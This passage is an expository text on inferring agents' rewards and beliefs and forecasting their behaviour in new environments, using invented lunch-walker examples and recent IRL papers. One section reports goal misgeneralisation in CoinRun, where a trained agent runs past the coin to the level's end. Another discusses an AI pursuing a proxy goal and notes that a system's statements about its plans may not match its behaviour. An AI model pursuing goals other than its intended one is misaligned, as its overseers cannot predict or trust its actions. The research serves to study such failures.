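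Describing rewards by features is the most common restriction. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that a modeller can check whenever the dynamics are known. Roughly, if no combination of the chosen features amounts to potential shaping, the behaviour determines the reward exactly. Their condition also covers safety constraints on the agent. If the walker's reward consists only of weights on cuisine and on blocks walked, it can't include extra reward for turning left at a particular corner, so the two-street problem doesn't arise.

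But Arora and Doshi's warning about features applies here too. If she likes the left-hand street for its shade, a model without shade among its features will attribute her turns to something else, perhaps a taste for the food at the far end.

### Watching the agent in two places

The modeller can also watch the agent in a second environment. In the two-street case, let g be how much more she values arriving at x than at y, and h how much more she values taking a than b. Before the swap, a is better than b by g + h, and we know from her choices that g + h = 1. After the swap, b leads to x, so b is better than a by g − h. If she now takes b 73% of the time, then g − h = 1 as well. The only solution is g = 1 and h = 0, which means she prefers x to y and doesn't care which street she takes to get there.

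Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this succeeds in general. They consider agents who share one reward but face different dynamics or have different discount factors, and whose choices follow a form of softmax in which the agent also values keeping its choices varied. One agent in a changing environment would serve as well. For any exact policy π in one environment, the rewards that would produce it are

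r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′, and v can be any function at all. Each state therefore leaves one number free. With two environments there are two such functions to find, but both formulas must give the same reward for every action in every state, and each match supplies an equation. Rolland and colleagues prove that the behaviour fixes the reward, up to an added constant, if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. Here |S| is the number of states, and the rank counts the independent equations.

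A grid of 100 squares with four moves gives 400 equations for 200 unknowns, and 199 of the equations must be independent. Rolland and colleagues simulated two agents on such a grid and found that this condition held when the agents differed only in their chance of a random slip to a neighbouring square, which was 0.4 for one and 0.2 for the other. It also held when the chance of slipping was the same but the discount factors differed. The leftover constant doesn't affect the agent's choices in their setting, because the agent acts forever and receives the constant at every step whatever it does. It would matter for a walk that ends at lunch, because adding a constant for every block changes how strongly the agent prefers a shorter route.

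The rank condition gives a yes-or-no answer for a modeller who knows both policies exactly. Real logs are finite, so a "yes" can be of little use in practice. Suppose the walker's second office is as far from the doughnut shop as the first but a tenth of a block further from the café. Her choices there reveal d − 3.1c, which together with d − 3c is formally enough to find both d and c. But from the second office the café-lover would choose the café 61.1% of the time and the tireless walker 62.2%. It would take about ten thousand lunches, or forty years of working days, to tell them apart at odds of 20 to 1.

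Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a more extreme case with a good state and a bad state. In both observed environments, the agent's actions have almost no effect on which state comes next, so its behaviour reveals almost nothing about which state it prefers. The rank condition still holds, but the exact opposite of the true reward explains the behaviour nearly perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in the good state, that opposite reward favours leaving it.

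They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. In each environment, potential shaping can change the reward in ways that don't affect the agent's behaviour. The angle measures how far apart two environments' sets of such changes are, ignoring the harmless constant. If the angle is large, a reward that approximately fits both agents will also predict approximately optimal behaviour under any other dynamics. They tested this on a simulated grid where one agent faced a north wind and the other an east wind, with between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and as it grew, the recovered reward worked better both in a south wind and in still air with each move command reassigned to a different direction.

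Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that a reward recovered from a single environment works in nearby ones, with an error that depends on how well it fitted, how much the dynamics changed and how far apart any two candidate rewards can be. That last quantity must be finite, which rules out the enormous potentials behind Skalse and Abate's worst cases, so the two papers agree. A modeller who has good reason to believe that the reward isn't enormous anywhere can expect it to keep working after a small change in the environment.

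The constants in these bounds are huge, so the bounds don't give a practical limit on how small the change must be. In the version of the two-environment theorem for softmax-like choice, if the agent has four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one factor alone is 4¹², or about 17 million. The bound also gets worse as the agent's choices become less noisy, much as the perfect walker revealed less than the fallible one. The theorems show which kinds of evidence help, but they can't give the restaurant owner a margin of error. In practice, the choice of second environment may matter more than the number of observations. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner pick the environment for each new demonstration and report that it then needs up to five times fewer demonstrations.

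### Forecasts that hold although the reward is unknown

A restaurant owner only needs to know where the walker will eat, and her past choices can settle that without settling her whole reward. Suppose her new office is one block down a side street, five blocks from the café and two from the doughnut shop. The café is still three blocks further than the doughnut shop, so the forecast depends on d − 3c, which the old log already determines. The forecast is therefore 0.62 for every walker who fits the log, including the café-lover and the tireless walker.

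Rolland and colleagues show that behaviour in two environments is enough to predict behaviour in a third if and only if observing the agent in the third as well would not narrow down its reward any further. This condition can be met without identifying the reward, which is impossible in many realistic settings. They prove that when part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions, no number of agents or environments can pin down the full reward. Suppose the walker's state includes the weather. She may love sunshine or be indifferent to it, but she gets the same sunshine wherever she eats, so her choice of lunch can't reveal which. Her lunches can still be predicted, because her feelings about sunshine don't affect where she eats.

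A test of this idea used a simulated grid of 400 states with a changing wind. Observing more than four agents, each under a different wind pattern, added no information about the reward. The recovered reward was still visibly different from the true one, but it produced the right policy under a wind pattern that none of the agents had faced.

Their other test used a standard economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The equations came from two settings, in which the fluctuations had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. Their rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but they were enough to forecast the firm's investment when the standard deviation was 0.6. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, they could recover it exactly. Both the firm and the grid agents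 were simulations that followed the assumed choice rule perfectly, so the tests confirm the algebra but don't show that real firms behave this way.

Economists call a forecast of the effect of an untried policy a counterfactual. Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues, among others, have studied which counterfactuals are identifiable when the underlying rewards are not. The simplest case is a change that adds a known amount to the reward. Suppose the café near the old office starts giving out a voucher worth 1 to the walker. The advantage of going to the café rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and the probability that she goes rises from 0.62 to 0.82, whichever candidate reward is right. Potential shaping doesn't affect this forecast, because two rewards that differ only by shaping still differ only by shaping after the same bonus is added to both. They therefore still produce the same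 policy, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same.

Now suppose there is no voucher, but roadworks make every block twice as tiring. The café-lover's probability of choosing the café falls to 0.27, while the tireless walker's stays at 0.62. The modeller knows that each block is twice as tiring but not how tiring it was before, so he can't tell how much to subtract. The roadworks have the same effect as the move to the new district, which doubled the distances.

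The voucher example also assumes that the modeller knows what the voucher is worth to her, in the same units as her lunches. He usually knows only its price. Rolland and colleagues mention a tax on financial trades. They say economists can assess its effect only if they know investors' preferences for trading. The government sets the rate, but an investor's response depends on how much the lost money matters compared with the reasons for making the trade.

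### The coin at the end of the level

Knowing the reward an artificial agent was trained on isn't enough to establish what it wants. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right end. The agent learned to play well, but when the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it and carried on to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles competently. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained for.

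"Get the coin" and "get to the end" call for the same moves on every training level, just as the café-lover and the tireless walker acted alike at the old office. An observer could therefore have watched any number of those levels without learning which goal better described the agent. A forecaster who put the programmers' reward into a planner would have predicted that the agent would stop for the coin, and would often have been wrong. The reward used in training is a sensible candidate for what an artificial agent wants, but it needs testing against other candidates.

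Training rewarded both goals equally, so the rewards could not distinguish between them, and neither could an observer. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often, because on those levels running straight to the end no longer earned the reward.

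## What if we do not know what the agent believes about the new place?

If someone walks to a café without knowing it is closed, a modeller who assumes she knew can wrongly conclude that she loves walking, as Steinhardt and Evans pointed out. An example with invented numbers shows how assuming an agent knows too much distorts the preferences we infer.

Suppose the café is four blocks from her home. A café-lover values a drink there at 5 and loses 0.5 per block walked, so the round trip subtracts 4. A walk-lover doesn't care about the café and gains 0.5 per block. Staying at home is worth 0, and β is 1. The modeller initially thinks she is ten times as likely to be a café-lover as a walk-lover.

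| | Café-lover | Walk-lover |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the trip if she knows the café is closed | −4 | 4 |
| Probability that she sets out | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Value of the trip if she thinks it 90% likely to be open | 0.5 | 4 |
| Probability that she sets out | 0.62 | 0.98 |

Suppose two modellers see her make one wasted trip to the closed café. The first assumes that she knew the opening hours, and raises the probability that she is a walk-lover from 0.09 to 0.85. The second assumes that she was 90% sure of finding the café open, and raises it only to 0.14. The next week she reads the hours on the door. The first modeller now forecasts an 83% chance that she will walk to the closed café again, and the second forecasts 15%.

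Steinhardt and Evans point out that a plan can look irrational to an observer when the agent knows something the observer doesn't. They also mention a person who takes a drug widely known not to work. The person may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. All three explanations fit the observation, but they lead to different predictions of what the person will do after reading the label.

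### Planning with a belief instead of a map

To model an agent with incomplete knowledge, the modeller replaces the agent's known state with a belief b(s), which gives a probability for every state the world might be in. After the agent takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief,

b′(s′) ∝ O(o|s′) Σ T(s′|s,a) b(s),

where the sum runs over the states s and O(o|s′) is the probability of observing o in state s′. The planner then computes a value for each action given a belief, instead of given a state:

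Q(b,a) = Σ b(s) R(s,a) + γ Σ P(o|b,a) V(b′).

The first sum is the reward the agent expects right away. The second sum covers everything it might observe next, and V(b′) is the value of continuing with the belief it would hold after that observation. Researchers call this model a partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, an action can be worth taking solely because of what it lets the agent observe.

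This is why a newcomer explores where a resident does not. Suppose a doughnut shop stands one block east of the walker's new office, in plain view. There may also be a café two blocks west, but she can't see past a bend one block along. The walker, a café-lover, values the café at 5 and the doughnut shop at 3, and loses 0.5 with each block she walks. Going straight to the doughnut shop is worth 2.5. If she walks to the bend and sees a café, she carries on and gets 4. If she sees none, she walks back past the office to the doughnut shop and gets 1.5.

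A newcomer who thinks there is a 50% chance of a café expects 2.75 from walking to the bend to look, compared with 2.5 from going straight to the doughnuts. A resident who knows there is no café would get only 1.5 by walking to the bend. With β at 1 and one softmax choice between the two plans, the newcomer looks 56% of the time and the resident 27%. With β at 10, the newcomer looks 92% of the time and the resident almost never. A modeller who assumed the newcomer had the full map would have to explain her walk to the bend as carelessness or a liking for the bend.

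Looking for the café is better, on average, than getting doughnuts if she thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the café is there. Suppose she starts at 30% and then passes someone carrying a paper cup, which is three times as likely if there is a café nearby. Her estimate rises to 56%, so looking becomes the better plan, although neither her tastes nor the streets have changed.

How long she expects to stay also matters. Finding the café gains her 1.5 on every later lunch, while looking and not finding it loses her 1, only once. If she plans for 20 lunches, looking on the first day is better than never looking, provided she thinks there is more than about a 3% chance the café is there. So the restaurant owner should expect new arrivals to wander more than visitors, and should make separate forecasts for their first week and third month.

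### Inferring beliefs and wants together

The modeller can observe neither the walker's beliefs nor her reward, and different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. A café-lover who thinks there is only a 10% chance of a café would go straight to the doughnut shop 68% of the time. A doughnut-lover, whose two rewards are reversed, would do so 73% of the time whatever she believed. Seeing the walker do this once therefore barely helps the modeller tell which she is. But if her phone then shows her a café round the bend, she will go there 82% of the time if she is a café-lover and 8% if she is a doughnut-lover.

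The remedy is to make each candidate a pair, consisting of a reward r and a starting belief b₀, and to score the recorded path under every pair:

P(r, b₀ | path) ∝ P(path | r, b₀) P(r, b₀).

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people reason this way. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch from a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck. The campus has two parking spots, so at most two trucks can come on any day. From his door the student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

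Sixteen observers watched this as an animation. They judged that he wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot, although no Mexican truck appeared in the scene.

The model that Baker and colleagues built reaches the same conclusion in four parts. For a single step,

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation).

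The student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his belief by Bayes' rule, and chooses actions by a softmax rule, with a small penalty for each step. The main experiment used 78 animations, which differed in the layout, the trucks present, the starting point and the path. Baker and colleagues left out five whose paths did not fit a rational agent. For each of the other 73, they compared the model's inferences with the observers' average ratings of how much the student wanted each truck and what he had first believed about the far spot.

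In a second experiment, observers were shown 19 scenes in which they could not see where three food carts stood. They knew which food the agent preferred and had to work out the carts' positions from his search. The table gives the cross-validated correlations with people's judgements in both experiments.

| Model | Wants | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
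| Agent knows the whole scene | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from the agent's motion, no planner | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model with an all-knowing agent could not match the belief ratings at all, because it cannot represent a false belief. It also did worse on wants, as in the closed-café case. A formula based on motion cues, which mostly counted movement towards each spot, matched the belief ratings as well as the full model did. But it had five weights fitted to those ratings and another five fitted to the ratings of wants. It needed 48 new weights for the hidden carts, where it did much worse.

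These tests examine how observers explain a path they have already seen, and the student was a cartoon. Baker (2012) points out in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* that the same kind of model can also predict actions from beliefs and desires. But not everything a forecaster has inferred about an agent will apply in a new place. The student's taste for Mexican food will probably hold on another campus, but his belief that the truck was behind a particular building is of no use there. The forecaster has to supply a new starting belief, based on what the agent has seen or heard of the new place and what the agent expects of similar places.

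### An agent that knows its old surroundings perfectly

In the medical example of Bellot and colleagues, an agent knew its training environment perfectly and was still unpredictable in new ones. To work out when this happens in general, they assume that the agent's world model is a structural causal model, a set of equations that computes each variable from other variables and unobserved influences. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under this model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that for every decision its world model gives the correct probabilities for everything observable in the training environment.

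The observer has unlimited records of the agent's circumstances, decisions and resulting utility in that environment. Then someone holds a variable Z at the value z, and the agent knows this. Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. When there are only two options, the two definitions are equivalent.

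In the medical example, the system chooses between treatments A and B. Blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1, and it is 1 in 40% of the training patients whichever treatment they receive. Among those patients, A helps everyone and B helps half. Across all the training patients, A helps 60% and B helps 40%, so the system prescribes A. Now a separate drug sets every patient's blood pressure to 1.

The records show what happens only to the 40% of patients who would have had that blood pressure anyway. Nobody has seen how either treatment works on the other 60% once their blood pressure is 1, so the system's world model could contain any answer for them. It might imply that A helps anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and that B helps between 20% and 80%.

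Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap as the expected utility of one decision minus that of the other, according to the agent's world model. In the worst case for A, the system believes that A helps 40% and B helps 80%, a gap of −0.4. In the worst case for B, it believes that B helps 20% and A helps 100%, a gap of −0.8. The observer could rule out one decision only if the other's worst-case gap were above zero. Both gaps are negative, so he can rule out neither, even though he knows exactly what the system did before and why.

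Theorem 1 generalises this comparison. Let Y be the agent's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let P_d and E_d be probabilities and averages in the training environment when the agent takes decision d. If the agent has no other information about the case, the observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z) E_d[Y|z] > P_d\*(z) E_d\*[Y|z] + 1 − P_d\*(z).

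The left side is the lowest expected utility that d could have in the agent's world model, and the right side is the highest that d* could have. The agent may also see some context c, such as the patient's age. Let j_d then be the share of training cases under decision d that had both this context and the value z, and m_d the share that did not have the value z. The condition becomes

j_d E_d[Y|c,z] / (j_d + m_d) > (j_d\* E_d\*[Y|c,z] + m_d\*) / (j_d\* + m_d\*).

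Whenever the condition fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct two world models that fit all the records, where d* is the best choice in one but not in the other.

A simple rule follows when there is no context and Z doesn't depend on the decision. Let q be the share of training cases in which Z already had the value z. The observer can rule out the worse decision only if the better one's advantage in those cases is greater than (1 − q)/q. If q is a half or less, no advantage is large enough. In the medical example, A's advantage is 0.5, so the observer could rule out B only if more than two thirds of the training patients already had the new blood pressure.

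The walker's employer might make a similar change by fixing lunch at one o'clock. If she already ate at one on 80% of days, a café advantage of more than 0.25 on those days would rule out the doughnut shop. If she ate at one on 40% of days, we could never rule it out from her past lunches, since she may have gone at one only when work was quiet.

These are worst cases, like those for ambiguous rewards. The bounds cover every world model that fits, and Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how probable each one is. An observer may have good reason to think the system treats blood pressure of 1 the same whether it is natural or drug-induced. In that case the system expects A to help everyone and B to help half, so it will choose A. This forecast rests on an assumption about the system's beliefs that the observer can't check against the records.

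### Better and worse evidence about the agent's world model

Bellot and colleagues also work out how the bounds change when the observer knows more or can assume less. The table gives their worst-case gaps for the medical example.

| What the observer can assume | Worst case for A | Worst case for B |
|---|---|---|
| The system's beliefs about training are exactly right | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs are right to within 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
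| It pursues a proxy that agrees with 90% of recorded successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Patients differ in an unspecified way, but the new blood-pressure figures are known | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure changes, and nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

The result in the last row is a theorem that holds for any data. If the agent knows that the causes of some variable will change but not how, the observer can never rule out any decision. Lucas drew a similar conclusion about arbitrary, unannounced policies. The row above it describes a move to older patients, 90% of whom have blood pressure of 1. The agent and the observer both know this new percentage, which helps the observer a little. Bellot and colleagues note that this bound is not exact, so the agent could be more predictable than the bound implies.

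The published limits for beliefs that are only approximately right assume that the system's probability for any event is off by at most 0.1. These limits come from a search over randomly drawn distributions, which can miss the worst case. Shifting 0.1 of probability in the least favourable direction for each treatment gives the true limits, −0.6 and −0.9, which are slightly worse than the published ones.

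In the proxy case, the system pursues its own idea of a healthy patient, and the observer assumes that it counts at least 90% of the patients recorded as healthy as healthy too. This doesn't limit how many of the patients recorded as unhealthy the system also counts as healthy, so it might count all of B's failures as successes. The worst-case gap therefore can't rise above zero, even with 100% agreement on the recorded successes. To rule anything out, the observer would also have to assume a limit on how often the system counts recorded failures as successes.

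Watching the agent in several environments improves the forecast if some of them already include part of the coming change. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds from several such environments are at least as tight as those from one. Suppose the new clinic will fix both diet and blood pressure, and only 40% of the original patients had the new values of both. The system has also worked in a clinic that fixes diet in the same way, where 80% of patients have blood pressure of 1. If A again helps all of that 80% and B helps half of them, A must help at least 80% of patients in the new clinic and B can help at most 60%, so the observer can now rule out B.

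### What the observer has to have seen

The theorem requires the observer to see the agent's utility as well as its decisions. This is realistic for an artificial agent whose training score is recorded, provided the agent actually pursues that score. But the restaurant owner can't see how much the walker enjoyed her lunch, so he is unsure what she wants as well as what she believes.

The records must also cover every decision available to the agent. Bellot and colleagues think this is reasonable if the agent explored before settling on a course of action. But an observer who arrives after the system has settled on A will see no results from B. The observer can infer that the system expected A to do at least as well as B on the old patients, but B could still help all of the new patients or none. Without data on B, A's worst-case gap falls from −0.4 to −0.6, and B's from −0.8 to −1. A log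 from the learning period is therefore more useful to a forecaster than one from years of routine operation.

Their results also assume unlimited data and a world without feedback loops, in which no variable affects its own causes. The second assumption is a poor fit for a street where the walker avoids crowds and is herself part of the crowd. They also don't use what an AI system says about its plans. An observer could ask the system what it would do, but they note that it isn't obvious that its answer will match its behaviour. Asking a walker whether she knows about the café round the bend is probably the easiest way to reduce uncertainty about what she believes.

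Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can't determine some of the system's beliefs from these records, including whether it believes a patient would have fared differently had he belonged to another group. Such a difference is one definition of unfair treatment.

### Must a capable agent know its world?

If every capable agent needed an accurate world model, a modeller could often use the true map in place of the agent's beliefs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind in *General agents contain world models*, where "world model" means an estimate of the environment's dynamics. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that researchers use the term for many different things, including video generators and learned simulators.

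Their agent accepts goals of up to n subgoals in sequence, and for each goal it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. It always sees the true state and doesn't choose at random. They show how to recover the dynamics by offering such an agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often a hiking robot slips on a certain step. We ask it to take the step 50 times and either slip at most k times or slip more than k times, and its first move must show which it is attempting. A competent robot picks the more likely option. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 5, it behaves as if the slip rate were about 10%.

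For a transition whose true probability is P, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.064 for an agent that can handle 50 subgoals and 0.014 for one that can handle 1,000. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the maximum error at 50 subgoals is 0.007, seven times the probability. A competent agent may therefore be quite wrong about rare events, which makes its behavior harder to predict if those events are common in the new place. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned anything about the dynamics.

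One experiment tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered dynamics was still low, and it shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This doesn't contradict the medical example, because Richens and colleagues consider new goals in a familiar environment, whereas Bellot and colleagues change the environment. The medical system knows exactly what each treatment does in training, but that knowledge doesn't determine what it believes would happen if someone fixed the patients' blood pressure. Richens and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new environments than with new goals, because the dynamics alone often don't reveal which of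 two simultaneous variables causes the other. They cite an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) showing that any agent adapting well to enough different changes must have learned the causes too.

A variant of the theorem may be more useful for forecasting. If the agent acts consistently with its own world model, even if that model is wrong, a modeller can use the same bets to recover it. The modeller could then find out what an AI system believes about a place instead of assuming it. This requires an agent that will pursue any goal the modeller sets, so it can't be used on a commuter or a rat. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the dynamics, not that the agent uses them to plan.

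Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random and don't see the full state, provided they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. He notes that, oddly, his theorem applies even when every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in his proof refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing, and they have no time limit, so after its first move the agent can do no better than wander at random. If the goals refer instead to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. When a newcomer to a district wants to find lunch before her break ends, her goal depends on what she can see and how long she takes, so a modeller can't infer from the theorem that she knows the district.

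## What if the agent does not plan as the model assumes?

A modeller can be right about what the walker wants and believes but wrong about how she chooses based on those wants and beliefs. Researchers call this misspecification, and it may not be detectable from the old log.

Suppose an agent can get lunch from a café, a doughnut shop or a vending machine, and likes them in that order. On nine days out of ten she goes to her favourite, and on the remaining days she tosses a coin between the other two. Her log shows 90% café, 5% doughnuts and 5% vending machine. A softmax planner with β at 1 reproduces those figures exactly if the café is worth 2.9 more to her than either alternative, which implies that she is indifferent between the other two. When the café closes for repairs, the planner therefore predicts 50% doughnuts and 50% vending machine, but she eats doughnuts nine days out of ten.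 Another year of data with the café open would not have revealed the error, and would have made the modeller more confident in the wrong model.

### Temptation on the way to the café

Human errors are often less random than a coin toss. Many people prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A constant discount factor γ can't produce this switch, because it makes one day's wait equally costly whenever the wait falls. Hyperbolic discounting can. It multiplies a reward that is d steps away by

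1/(1 + kd),

where k sets how steeply the agent discounts. With k at 1 per day, $110 tomorrow counts as 55 against 100 for the money today. A month ahead, the same two sums count as 3.44 and 3.23, so the larger one wins.

Evans and colleagues build this into a planner by adding the delay d to the value of an action:

Q(s,a,d) = R(s,a)/(1 + kd) + Σ T(s′|s,a) P(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′,d+1).

The delay d is 0 when the agent acts. The model must also specify how the agent predicts its own later choices, P(a′|s′). A naive agent assumes it will keep weighing things as it does now, so it predicts those choices with the delay at d + 1. A sophisticated agent knows it will be impatient again when the time comes, so it predicts them with the delay reset to 0.

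On their street grid, Alice is the naive walker. She takes the shortest route towards the vegetarian café, which leads past a doughnut shop, and ends up eating at the shop. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. In an example with invented numbers, the café is worth 5 and doughnuts 3, k is 1 per minute, and there is no penalty for walking and no random error. One branch of the doughnut chain is on the main street, two minutes before the café. Another is slightly closer to the office, in a different direction.

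| Lunch, as valued from the office | Minutes away | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Café along the main street | 10 | 0.455 |
| Café by the back street | 12 | 0.385 |
| Doughnuts at the near branch | 7 | 0.375 |
| Doughnuts on the main street | 8 | 0.333 |

Alice sets out along the main street for the café. Two minutes before she reaches the doughnut shop, she values the two lunches equally. At the shop door she values the doughnuts at 3 and the café at only 1.67, so she goes in. Beth foresees that she would buy doughnuts if she took the main street, so she takes the back street.

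Now suppose the back street closes. Alice never used it, so she still sets out for the café and still eats doughnuts on the main street. Beth can now reach the café only by passing a shop where she would give in, so she goes straight to the near branch. Evans and colleagues add that she might walk past the shop if she valued the café enough to resist, which here means more than 9. But then she would not have needed the back street, so her earlier detours make the near branch the better forecast.

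A modeller whose planner leaves out temptation will get this wrong. To explain why Beth walks for twelve minutes when ten would do, he adds a small reward for walking down the back street. His model then fits every lunch in her log, but when the back street is closed, it predicts that she will take the main street to the café.

The modeller would also misread Alice, who walks a minute further than she needs to for her doughnuts. He would conclude that she likes the doughnut shop's main-street branch best. Suppose her office then moves to a spot ten minutes from the café and eight minutes from that branch, in the opposite direction. The modeller would predict that she will go to the branch. Alice instead sets off for the café, as she always has, and gets there because she no longer passes a doughnut shop on the way.

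### What a few lunches can show

Temptation is only one possible explanation of Alice's path, and in the example it works only if the café is worth between about 4.1 and 9 to her. Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such paths. One group of 120 had already seen two lunches suggesting a preference for the café, and knew that the walker had accurate information. They rated giving in to temptation (or avoiding it, on Beth's path) as the most plausible explanation. Another 71 people, without this background, wrote their own explanations. They more often said that the walker had a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer branch was open, or simply preferred one place. The fitted model also favoured those explanations, because temptation required a narrow range of values.

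Each explanation leads to a different forecast. Once somebody tells Alice about the nearer branch, she will go there if she hadn't known about it, but she will keep going to the main-street branch if she prefers it.

In a further case, the same walker eats doughnuts at two of three lunches and takes Beth's detour to the café at the other. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05) that she prefers the café, whereas a model that only counted her choices would favour doughnuts. The probability rises if the modeller starts by assuming that very noisy choice is less likely. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54% also judged that she preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café lunch as a random error. This requires a lot of randomness, so its forecasts of her later lunches spread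 the probability widely over the options.

Both 0.59 and 54% are close to an even split, and agreement with human judges doesn't show that the judges were right about a fictional walker. But the case does show that a model that assumes the wrong planning errors can both get the preference backwards and make vague forecasts.

### Late papers and dull days

Steinhardt and Evans ran a similar comparison on procrastination. A woman has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1, and finishing brings a reward R that the modeller has to infer. She waits until the last possible day and then does it. A rational agent would either start on the first day or never start, because waiting gains nothing. The standard model allows softmax noise but no hyperbolic discounting, so after six days of waiting it assigns a very high probability to R being less than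 1, which would mean she doesn't care about the paper. When she finishes on day nine, the model's estimate of R jumps back to roughly where it began, because the whole record is now attributed to noise. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

Suppose R is 2.5 and arrives the day after she does the work, with k at 1 per day. Working today is worth 2.5/2 − 1 = 0.25 to her, and working tomorrow is worth 2.5/3 − 1/2 = 0.33, so every day she plans to start tomorrow. On the last day she works, because 0.25 is better than nothing. If her editor had moved the deadline up to day six, she would have written the paper then. The standard model, fitted to her first five days, would probably have forecast that she would let the deadline pass. Fitted to all nine days, it would treat her as choosing at random between working and waiting, and so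 predict that she starts the next paper on the first day half the time, which a procrastinator almost never does.

Forgetting leads to similar misreadings. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them. A model that assumes she never forgets may infer that she wants to reset passwords. It would then predict that she will keep resetting them after she installs a password manager.

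A model with such an error can still pass a check of its accuracy. In the example of the person who does 99 days of dull work towards a goal on day 100, suppose one model wrongly assumes that she enjoys dull work and gives it a probability of 0.99 every day. That model gives what she actually does on day 100 a probability of only 0.01. A second model includes the goal but overestimates how often she will slack off, and gives her actual behaviour a probability of 0.94 each day. The first model still makes the whole record 1.8 times as probable as the second does, so a modeller who uses Bayes' rule will shift towards the first model, although the second is better.

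A more detailed record might expose the error, since somebody studying for an exam studies differently from somebody who enjoys textbooks. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable but offer a counterexample from language modelling. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated text as a simple sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on trees. Steinhardt and Evans suggest finding the few predictions that depend most on what the person wants, such as the one for day 100, and concentrating on getting those right. They also warn that most available data consist of short snapshots of many people, in which day 100 may never appear.

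### Which errors do no harm

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which mistakes about the choice rule a modeller can make and still infer an adequate reward, given unlimited data from one environment. They considered two standards of adequacy. The easier standard is that the inferred reward picks out the policies that are truly best for the agent, and the harder one is that it ranks all policies correctly.

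| The modeller assumes | The best policies come out right if the agent really | The whole ranking comes out right if the agent really |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax choice | gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest | follows softmax, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy, in which the agent also values varied choices | follows a rule with no simple description | follows the same rule, with any weight on variety |
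| Optimal choice | takes every optimal action, and only those | (never guaranteed) |

The walker with the vending machine meets the condition for the best policies under softmax. Her most frequent choice is the best one, so the modeller correctly learns that she likes the café most. He doesn't learn how she ranks the other two, which he needed to know once the café closed. Alice doesn't meet even the easier condition, because at the shop door she usually picks the doughnuts although she values the café more. Neither standard guarantees anything about a new map, since the theorem on changed dynamics applies even when the choice rule is right.

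A wrong β does not affect the forecasts, because the data determine only β multiplied by the reward. If β is really 2 and the modeller assumes 1, he infers rewards twice as large, and the product is unchanged. Raising β changed the forecast in the one-lunch calculation only because the modeller had fixed the rewards in advance.

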